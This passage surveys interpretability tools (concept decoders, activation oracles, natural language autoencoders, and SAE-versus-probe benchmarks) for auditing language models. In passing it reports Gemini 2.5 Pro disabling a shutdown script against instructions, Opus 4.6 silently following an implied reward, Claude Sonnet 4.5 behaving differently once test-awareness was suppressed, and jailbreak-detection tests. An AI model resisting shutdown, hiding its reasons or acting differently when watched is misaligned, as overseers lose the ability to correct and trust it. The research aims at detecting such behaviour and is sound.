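Here W scores 32,768 possible concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores for each token, and E turns these into a vector for the reader. The encoder resembles a TopK SAE's, but it is trained to help the reader predict text instead of to rebuild the activation. It never receives the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions. Because the reader doesn't receive the original activation, an investigator can trace every answer to a limited set of concepts and look up their labels.

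Huang and colleagues trained the pair without labels on passages of web text, each cut into three parts of 16 tokens. The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, read the first two parts. The encoder compressed the activations from the second part, and the reader used them to predict the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the reader on questions about what the subject model assumes about its users. On gender and age, which they had held out of training, the reader eventually did about as well as a LatentQA reader given the full activations.

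The researchers then tested whether the decoder could report things the subject model would not. In one test, they asked Llama for prime numbers it hadn't memorized, such as the 9,973rd, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they later asked Llama about shortcuts, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. Both the LatentQA reader and the concept decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did, but the concept decoder did best when the researchers removed its list of concepts and gave it the raw activations.

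Other tests used *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. When the dangerous request was part of a dream, the decoder identified it in about 50 per cent of cases, while every other method stayed below 30 per cent. The list also hurt the decoder's performance on a more complicated jailbreak, where removing the list more than tripled its success rate. Without the list, the decoder still beat a LatentQA reader with the same architecture and training data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the list may have taught the decoder to pay attention to finer details.

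The benefit of the list is clearest when an answer is surprising. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error, which is good reason to believe the decoder here.

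Their other example is weaker. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. That label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might well be active on harmless prompts. The researchers had also asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, a question that may have prompted an answer about liability.

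Training on more text improved the concepts at first, but the gains levelled off at around 100 million tokens. By then, SAEs with 50 active features per token had better interpretability scores. SAEs also had more features directly related to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Training the whole system to answer questions therefore didn't produce a better set of concepts, though it may have made them more convenient to use.

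### Whether the reader must be a copy

In the LatentQA, activation oracle and concept decoder experiments, the reader started as a copy of the subject model. One reason to use a copy is that it already shares the subject's coordinates. A different model can represent the same information in unrelated coordinates, so it would have to learn to translate between the two.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained several readers to describe SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B, inserting each feature as if it were a word. Where needed, readers from another model family or with activations of a different size also learned a linear translation. The researchers then tested the readers on new features and on whole activations, which no reader had received in training. Scores are out of 100. For features, they measure how similar the description is to existing labels, and for whole activations,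 how well it predicts where the activation's direction is strong in other text.

| Reader | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same as the subject) | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation trained beforehand | 74 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, translation started at random | 64 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (SelfIE) | 40 | 43 |
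| Label of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence of privileged access. But two models closely related to the subject did about as well as the subject on features, and nearly as well on whole activations. The table fits better with their more specific explanation, that the reader's activations need to resemble the subject's. When Gemma 2 9B was the subject, its instruction-tuned version was a much better reader than Gemma 2 9B itself, scoring 57 against 43.

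The unrelated Qwen model learned to describe features reasonably well, but it did worse than the untrained copy on whole activations. A model that reads a different model's activations may therefore learn to interpret the kind of vector it was trained on without learning to interpret other kinds. It also needs more data. When trained on 1,024 features per layer, less than 1 per cent of the total, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score on features, while Qwen reached only 35 per cent.

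In two further experiments, readers predicted how the subject's output would change. In one, Li and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with ones from a sentence about Rome. A Qwen reader predicted the outcome exactly in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for a Llama reader. But a Qwen reader trained without the inserted activation got 60 per cent. Reading the activation therefore accounts for less than half of the Qwen reader's advantage over the Llama reader. The rest probably comes from its ability to predict how a model like itself tends to complete such sentences.

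The other experiment didn't involve activations. The subject answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the reader had to predict its answer without the hint. With Qwen as the subject, the Qwen reader was right 83 per cent of the time and the Llama reader 58 per cent. A copy of the subject may be able to do this by answering the question itself. That ability is useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model has special access to its internal states.

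For audits, an oracle built from a close relative of the audited model may even be preferable to one built from an exact copy. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles for the Taboo models from the original Gemma, which had not been trained to keep a word secret. An oracle built from a modified model might have kept some of that model's tendency to withhold the word. The original was similar enough to the modified models for its oracles to read some of the secret words, but each modified model differed from it in only one narrow way. Karvonen and colleagues note that realistic training changes a model in many more ways, and they leave open how well an oracle would work after such changes.

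## The case for training a model to describe activations without labels

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, such as what an instruction said or which words came next in a text. Nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct accounts of what a model was planning or suspecting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, see the reliance on known answers as the main limitation of question-answering readers, because it restricts training to a narrow range of examples and leaves the rest to generalization. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, is trained through reconstruction instead. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's summary for a general audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a good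 explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The researchers also worry that a question can invite a guess. An investigator who asks an oracle whether a model thinks its user is Russian has already supplied the idea, and the oracle may answer "yes" only because it sounds plausible. An NLA receives no question, so if its explanation mentions Russian, the mention more likely comes from the activation. When the researchers studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in it. They say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation.

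A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without being given a question, but it can only describe an activation using the features in its dictionary, and someone has to label those features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA) as replacing that learned dictionary with ordinary English.

### From an activation to text and back

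Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the subject model, which stays unchanged. The first half, the *verbalizer*, gets a fixed prompt to write a few short descriptions of a vector, with a placeholder where the vector belongs. The activation replaces the placeholder's usual token vector, and the verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time. It never receives the text the subject model was processing.

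The inserted vector comes from a later layer, which creates the same mismatch as in Patchscopes. The researchers multiply it by a large constant, which makes it much longer than an ordinary token vector. They suspect that this length lets it pass through the early layers mostly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

The second half, the *reconstructor*, gets only the explanation, in a fixed prompt that presents it as text to summarize. A learned linear map, plus a constant, turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction. The reconstructor has only the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from, so it is smaller than the verbalizer. For Gemma 3 27B, kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a 27-billion-parameter verbalizer and a 19-billion-parameter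 reconstructor.

### Regression for one half, reinforcement learning for the other

Training tries to minimize the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations h and the explanations z that the verbalizer writes for them. R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at right angles and 4 for one pointing the opposite way.

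Take "juge" once more, and keep only its legal and French parts, (4, 3). Scaled to length 1, this is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the verbalizer writes three explanations for it, and the reconstructor turns each into a vector:

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| French legal text | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 |
| Legal text | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| French recipe | (0, 1) | 0.80 |

The reconstructor can learn from these examples by ordinary regression. Its output is a list of numbers that changes smoothly with its weights, so the researchers can calculate how to adjust each weight to bring an output of (0.7, 0.7) closer to the target, (0.8, 0.6).

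This doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is words. A small change to its weights can make a word slightly more probable, but it can't make "recipe" slightly more like "legal text". There is therefore no direct way to calculate from the error how to change the weights that produced the word. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by treating the negative of the error as a reward and making explanations with high rewards more probable. For the NLAs they released for open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which compares several explanations of the same activation. The average error in the table is about 0.41, so GRPO would make "French legal text" more probable and "French recipe" less probable, and leave "legal text" almost unchanged.

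Both updates happen at each training step. The Claude NLAs used a slightly different reward, the negative logarithm of the error. The researchers had introduced the logarithm to handle a few unusually long activation vectors in Gemma, but it is no longer needed for that purpose because activations are now scaled to length 1. In informal tests, dropping the logarithm slowed training but substantially improved the writing at the same level of reconstruction.

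### Why the explanations stay in English

The reconstructor learns from everything the verbalizer writes, whether or not it is true. If the verbalizer always described French legal text as "French recipe", the reconstructor would learn to turn that phrase into the right activation, and the reconstruction error would be small even though the explanation was false. The verbalizer could also write gibberish, as long as the reconstructor learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use two measures to prevent this.

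One is a *warm start*, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. When both halves began as copies of the subject model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. For the warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the subject model's activation at the last token of each. They gave the same texts to Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote short summaries of the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse.

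An NLA is therefore not entirely unsupervised. It is first trained on Claude's guesses about what a language model might represent, which could bias its later explanations. The format of Claude's summaries does persist through the later training. For *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a researcher generated explanations for 40,000 tokens with an NLA for Gemma 3 12B. Almost all of those the researcher read had the same three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the surrounding text with a comment, and a description of the current token. Claude had been instructed to put the description of the final token last.

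Removing that last part increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together. This is plausible because the current token strongly affects the activation. But it also means a good reconstruction score may depend largely on a description of a token that the investigator can look up.

The other measure is a penalty that the researchers add to the verbalizer's objective:

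β · KL(verbalizer now ‖ verbalizer after the warm start)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty. A single explanation z contributes β(log p_now(z) − log p_start(z)), where p_start is its probability after the warm start and p_now is its current probability. An explanation that has become a thousand times more probable since the warm start therefore contributes about 6.9β. Gibberish was extremely improbable after the warm start, so the verbalizer would incur a large penalty for adopting it.

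This protects the text's fluency better than its accuracy. "French recipe" is fluent English, so a verbalizer could learn to produce it more often with little penalty. The researchers found little sign of hidden codes in the explanations, but the writing got worse during training and false claims about the input remained common.

### What improves during training

The warm start alone usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises FVE by roughly the same amount.

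Others have reached similar values. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, reports that FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 after 800 steps of reinforcement learning. *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, the page for a released Qwen2.5 7B verbalizer, gives 0.75 on the kind of text used in training. Small differences between these figures mean little because FVE depends on the baseline used in its formula. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, the page for another reproduction, warns that a different baseline would add about 10 percentage points.

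A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more informative explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations separately. They chose five settings in which they could anticipate some of the information in an activation, and checked whether the explanations contained it. The settings included classifying a text, identifying traits of the user such as gender or occupation, and two they called CoT Hints and Safety Sandbagging. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The sandbagging test was about whether the model had ethical reasons for its answer.

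They ran these tests on NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, at several points in training. Scores improved on all five tests for all three models. This supports the central claim, since the reinforcement learning had rewarded only reconstruction.

Some gains were small. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83 to 86 per cent, so it already had most of its ability on that test after the warm start, which used Claude's summaries. The researchers suggest that the missing information may be absent from the chosen activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy.

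FVE was also a poor guide for comparing models. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout but did best on four of the five tests. This could be because Opus is a more capable writer or because its activations contain more of the relevant information. The three NLAs also differed in training length and settings, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can show that one version of an NLA is more informative than another, but not that investigators need an NLA to get the information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing NLAs on information that a model can't or won't state when asked. One test uses English essays by people with nine native languages, and the NLA's explanations have to reveal the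 writer's native language. As a check, Qwen3 8B is also given the essay and asked directly for the writer's native language, using 32 different wordings of the question.

### Changing the explanation to change the output

The reconstructor also lets researchers change a model's activations by editing English text. In the experiment with the carrot couplet, they reconstructed activations from the original explanation, which was about rabbits, and from a version edited to be about a mouse. They then steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference between the two. The reconstructions are imperfect, but subtracting one from the other cancels errors that affect both equally, so the difference should mostly reflect the edit.

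In one case, the second line changed from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse". One of the odder results was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the added vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model never ended the couplet with "rabbit". But at every strength, fewer than 80 per cent of the completions ended with "mouse" or "house".

They also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The weak results on Opus may therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

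The rhyme result could have a simpler explanation. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had planned the rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions implying that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In five explanations of the activation at the last character of that line, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and averaged the resulting differences. Adding this average to the activation increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The model still answered with a number every time.

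This is better evidence that the edit affected how the model represented the reward, because the edit didn't name an odd number. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Neither experiment fully tests the verbalizer. The reconstructor is adapted from the subject model, so it might turn almost any pair of texts about rabbits and mice into a useful steering vector, even a pair that someone wrote without seeing the activation. The experiments show that the reconstructor can translate English into directions that affect the model, but they don't establish whether the original explanation was accurate. A comparison with edited texts from a person or an ordinary language model would help to test that.

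### Chalnev's version

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar round trip through text in 2023, before the NLA paper, under the name Consistency Lens. Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method as the NLA paper and described early results in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*. The term "cycle consistent" comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

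Chalnev's reader model for Qwen3 8B is an activation oracle that describes a middle-layer activation in up to 128 tokens, and a second model turns the description back into a vector. The reward is the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors, which ranks descriptions in the same order as squared error when the vectors have length 1. Training took 4,000 steps of GRPO, with four candidate descriptions per activation and a KL penalty. The biggest difference is probably the warm start, for which Chalnev used questions with known answers from Pan and colleagues' data and the task of predicting nearby tokens, but no summaries.

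The reconstructions reached a cosine of about 0.8. In the "juge" example, the reconstruction from "legal text" also scored about 0.8, although it had lost the French part entirely. Converting a cosine to FVE requires knowing the size of the activations' mean. If the activations and reconstructions all have length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. If the activations have a mean of zero, their variance is 1 and the FVE is 0.6. If their mean has a squared length of 0.5, their variance is only 0.5, and the same error gives an FVE of 0.2.

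Chalnev then checked whether a description was specific enough to identify its activation among 1,000 candidates. The reconstruction made from the description was closest to the correct activation 95.7 per cent of the time. The descriptions were much less reliable about what the activation contained. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the model recovered the structure of the situation but made up the details, describing Sarah giving away marbles.

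On simple multiplications, the descriptions never gave the exact answer when it had two or three digits. Using a linear probe, Chalnev could read the first digit of every two-digit answer from the same position, so the activation contained at least some of the missing information. The reader had not learned to report it from the reconstruction reward, possibly because one digit changes only a small part of the activation and getting it wrong lowers the reward very little.

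Chalnev concludes that the reward mainly teaches the reader to guess the surrounding text, because a model that receives the right text will produce a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found some quoting of the input, but they point out that their explanations are too short to repeat all of it. Their results look better than Chalnev's, though the comparison involves much larger models, longer explanations and a different warm start. Chalnev suspects that the starting point matters a lot, because training will reinforce whatever the reader starts out doing, whether that is describing activations or guessing text.

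### What an NLA costs

For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. That is 576 GPU hours, not counting the warm start. The Llama 3.3 70B activation oracle took about 90 GPU hours to train on somewhat newer GPUs, although that model is more than twice as large.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. The researchers consider this about the limit of what is practical. Audits often involve longer transcripts, so investigators have to choose which parts to examine. An SAE or a linear probe needs only a few matrix multiplications per activation, so it could run on far more text.

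### Using one verbalizer for other layers and models

The need to train verbalizers would matter less if one verbalizer could describe many kinds of activations. The easiest case is activations from a modified version of the model it was trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lost little FVE on models given light additional training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers, without retraining them, to 12 models trained for the Taboo test. The explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

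A verbalizer also seems able to describe activations from other layers. In *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a researcher applied one verbalizer to all 28 layers of a model. The results were better than a random baseline at every layer, but no better than shuffled explanations at the first two layers and the last. The researcher argues that a few verbalizers spread across a network could cover most of it.

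In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a verbalizer the directions of individual SAE features from Gemma 3 27B instead of the full activations it was trained on. Some of the explanations were reasonable labels for the features, and Lin and Chanin say they have no idea why. When they gave the reconstructor a feature's existing label, it almost never produced a vector close to the feature's direction. In *SAEVerbalizer 27B*, THU-KEG later trained a model specifically to label features, using 48,000 pairs of features and explanations.

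Another experiment in 2026 used this trick to read features from a different model. The researcher ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B and fitted a linear map from Qwen's activations at layer 20 to Gemma's at layer 41. On sentences left out of the fitting, the mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with Gemma's real activations. The researcher then mapped 45 SAE features from Qwen into Gemma's space and used Gemma's verbalizer to describe them.

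The researcher used a small text-similarity model to compare each explanation with the one that Qwen's own verbalizer gave for the same feature, then subtracted the average similarity to Qwen's explanations of the other features. Without this subtraction, the similar style of all NLA explanations would inflate the scores. The average difference was 0.16, where 0 would mean that nothing specific to the feature had survived. It rose to 0.21 when the researcher mixed each feature with an average Gemma activation, which probably made it look more like the verbalizer's usual input.

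Gemma's explanations often kept the broad topic but could change the details. One described a feature for food and recipes as being about preparing mushrooms, and someone with only that explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. The experiment also covered only one pair of models, and its reference explanations came from another verbalizer that may have been wrong itself.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because this experiment used only individual features, while their Qwen reader had trouble mainly with whole Llama activations. There is some evidence that the reader doesn't have to be related to the subject model even for whole activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a small reader based on Qwen3 4B did better on larger models' activations than readers matched to those models. The small reader first turns an activation into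 text, then answers questions from that text.

### Turning a verbalizer into an oracle

If training on reconstruction teaches a model to interpret activations in general, the resulting verbalizer should learn to answer questions about them more easily than an ordinary language model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by training four versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer, from different points in its training, on Pan and colleagues' question-answering data. For comparison, they trained a plain copy of Opus 4.6 on the same data, along with models that had first learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens of text preceding an activation, a task similar to one Karvonen and colleagues had used.

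All four versions of the verbalizer beat the plain copy. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes did better than later ones. The models trained to predict preceding text were often just as good and took less computation. Their main weakness was that after two to three million training texts, they tried to reproduce the input in the CoT Hints test instead of answering the question.

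The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because rewording a question could change them by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The researchers conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle. They suggest mixing questions into the reconstruction training so that one model could both describe an activation unprompted and answer follow-up questions about it.

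## The case for simpler tools

Linear probes, prompts and direct questions take far less work than the methods described so far. A researcher can train a probe on a few hundred labeled examples, and asking a model a question requires no training. Supporters of these simpler tools argue that an interpretability method is worth using only if it outperforms those tools on a task with a known answer.

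The main reason to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on practical tasks is that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so SAE features can't be checked directly. Researchers have often relied on reconstruction error instead, but it is unclear what a lower error lets anyone do. Tasks such as detecting harmful requests have answers that don't depend on any theory of features. A method that describes a model's concepts correctly ought to help with some of these tasks. If a linear probe does just as well, the method's success is weak evidence that its features are special.

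### Google DeepMind's pragmatic position

The best-known statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now starts projects from a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence go well, and chooses a *proxy task* that measures progress toward it on today's models. For example, if the North Star is to find evidence that a model is scheming, the proxy task could be to discover a hidden goal that other researchers trained into a model.

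The team also recommends *method minimalism*, which means trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's chain of thought before anything more complicated. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. They read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

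The other main example does involve activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Researchers had hoped that SAEs would find cleaner directions for concepts, but according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, SAEs did not beat this simple form of steering.

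The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. It now thinks it would have learned faster from proxy tasks.

One objection is that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and nobody can choose a proxy task for a discovery in advance. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to keep working that way, but expects researchers to do too much of it anyway because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, argues that comparisons with baselines favor work that improves a metric over work that produces understanding. The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding, for instance by checking a surprising prediction that follows from an explanation.

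### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which they had expected SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe can use every coordinate of an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. The researchers thought a probe restricted to a few SAE features would instead rely on concepts such as danger or violence, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

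The researchers trained both kinds of probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocuous changes that weren't in the training data.

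They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

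The ordinary probe had an advantage because it learned its direction from examples of harmful intent, while nothing in an SAE's training requires it to have a feature for that concept. The SAE also lost some of the relevant information. On familiar data, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the real activations, but on unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 lower. Smith and colleagues add that harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help. They couldn't tell which of these explanations was right.

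The SAE did help the researchers improve the data. Only the harmless training set contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two sets. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, which probably also helped the ordinary probe. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone. Even so, they gave SAE research a lower priority because of their results and similar findings by others.

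### Testing probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might be an unusually bad concept for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers, including a small neural network.

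With several SAE probes and over 100 datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes beat the other methods by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each dataset using validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with the SAE probes among the options and once without, to see whether SAEs add anything to the tools a researcher already has.

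With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder, since a good set of concepts should help most when the data is poor:

- With scarce data (as few as two examples), adding SAE probes to the options brought no average improvement.
- With imbalanced classes, where between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples were positive, there was again no improvement.
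- With wrong labels on up to half the training examples, the validation labels were unreliable too, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no overall advantage.
- With test examples that differed systematically from the training data, on eight datasets, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression.

One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". An SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on a French translation of the text. The feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The SAE had learned something narrower than the concept the researchers wanted, and the probe that relied on it had the same limitation.

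Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But their baseline still used only the last token. Taking the highest value of each raw coordinate works badly, because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. They therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens to use:

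score = Σₜ aₜ(v · hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, the learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is the direction for the concept. When the baselines could use this option, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit of SAEs had therefore come from using more of the text. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes the same pattern in several experiments. SAEs looked promising at first, then lost their advantage once the researchers found a strong baseline.

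### Steering and detection in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering models and detecting concepts. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing labels of SAE features. For each concept, a language model helped to create 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. A language model also graded the steered outputs from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, so it is 0 if any of them is 0.

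The table gives averages over the four layers. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
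| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting worked best for steering because developers train these models to follow instructions, and including a topic in an answer is an easy one to follow. In detection, the leading methods had learned from examples of each concept, while the SAE feature in the sixth row was chosen by its automatically written label. Using the same training examples to choose the feature closed most of the gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels at least partly explain the SAEs' low scores.

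The detection test also seems rather easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, probably because the examples' vocabulary gave away many of the concepts. Simple methods didn't always win, either. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features, probably because the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce text about the concept.

### Concepts known in advance

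In all these tests, the researchers chose the concept before using the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this explains the negative results. They distinguish between acting on a known concept, such as making an answer mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and discovering an unknown one, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline. Someone asking the second kind of question has no concept to train a probe on, but can check which SAE features predict clicks.

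A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know in advance that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues also give a reason to expect SAEs to underperform on known concepts. An SAE's features are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. This is a good argument for raw activations in general, but it doesn't guarantee that a *linear* probe will do better. As in the French-and-dog example, an activation can hold information that a linear decoder misses, and SAE features could in principle make that information easier to use. The results on 113 datasets show that this rarely happened in practice.

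Kantamneni and colleagues' study also includes two small tests of discovery, in which the simpler tools did surprisingly well. In a dataset of texts by people and ChatGPT, the SAE feature that best separated the two groups responded mainly to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. But an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so it could have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

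The other dataset contained sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Both a single SAE feature and an ordinary probe exposed sentences with wrong labels. Where a majority of three language models disagreed with the original label, the SAE feature matched the models' judgment considerably more often than the probe did. This may be because the SAE was never trained on the wrong labels.

The probe was trained on labels that came with both datasets. An investigator who has only unlabeled transcripts can't start by training a probe. A probe also combines everything that helps it predict the label into one direction, while an SAE can show several separate patterns. The evidence against SAEs is therefore weaker for discovery than for detection, although these examples show that discoveries need baselines too.

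Google DeepMind's team largely agrees with Peng and colleagues. It considers SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. For example, a researcher could use an SAE to get the idea that question marks matter, then test it with a probe. The two groups disagree mostly about how much effort SAEs deserve, which depends partly on how well they work in audits of whole models.

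### Whether newer results change the verdict

Another reply is that the tests used early SAEs and better ones might beat simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues checked for improvement across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on ordinary tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The number of features also made little difference. Tests on synthetic data suggest that the problem persists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

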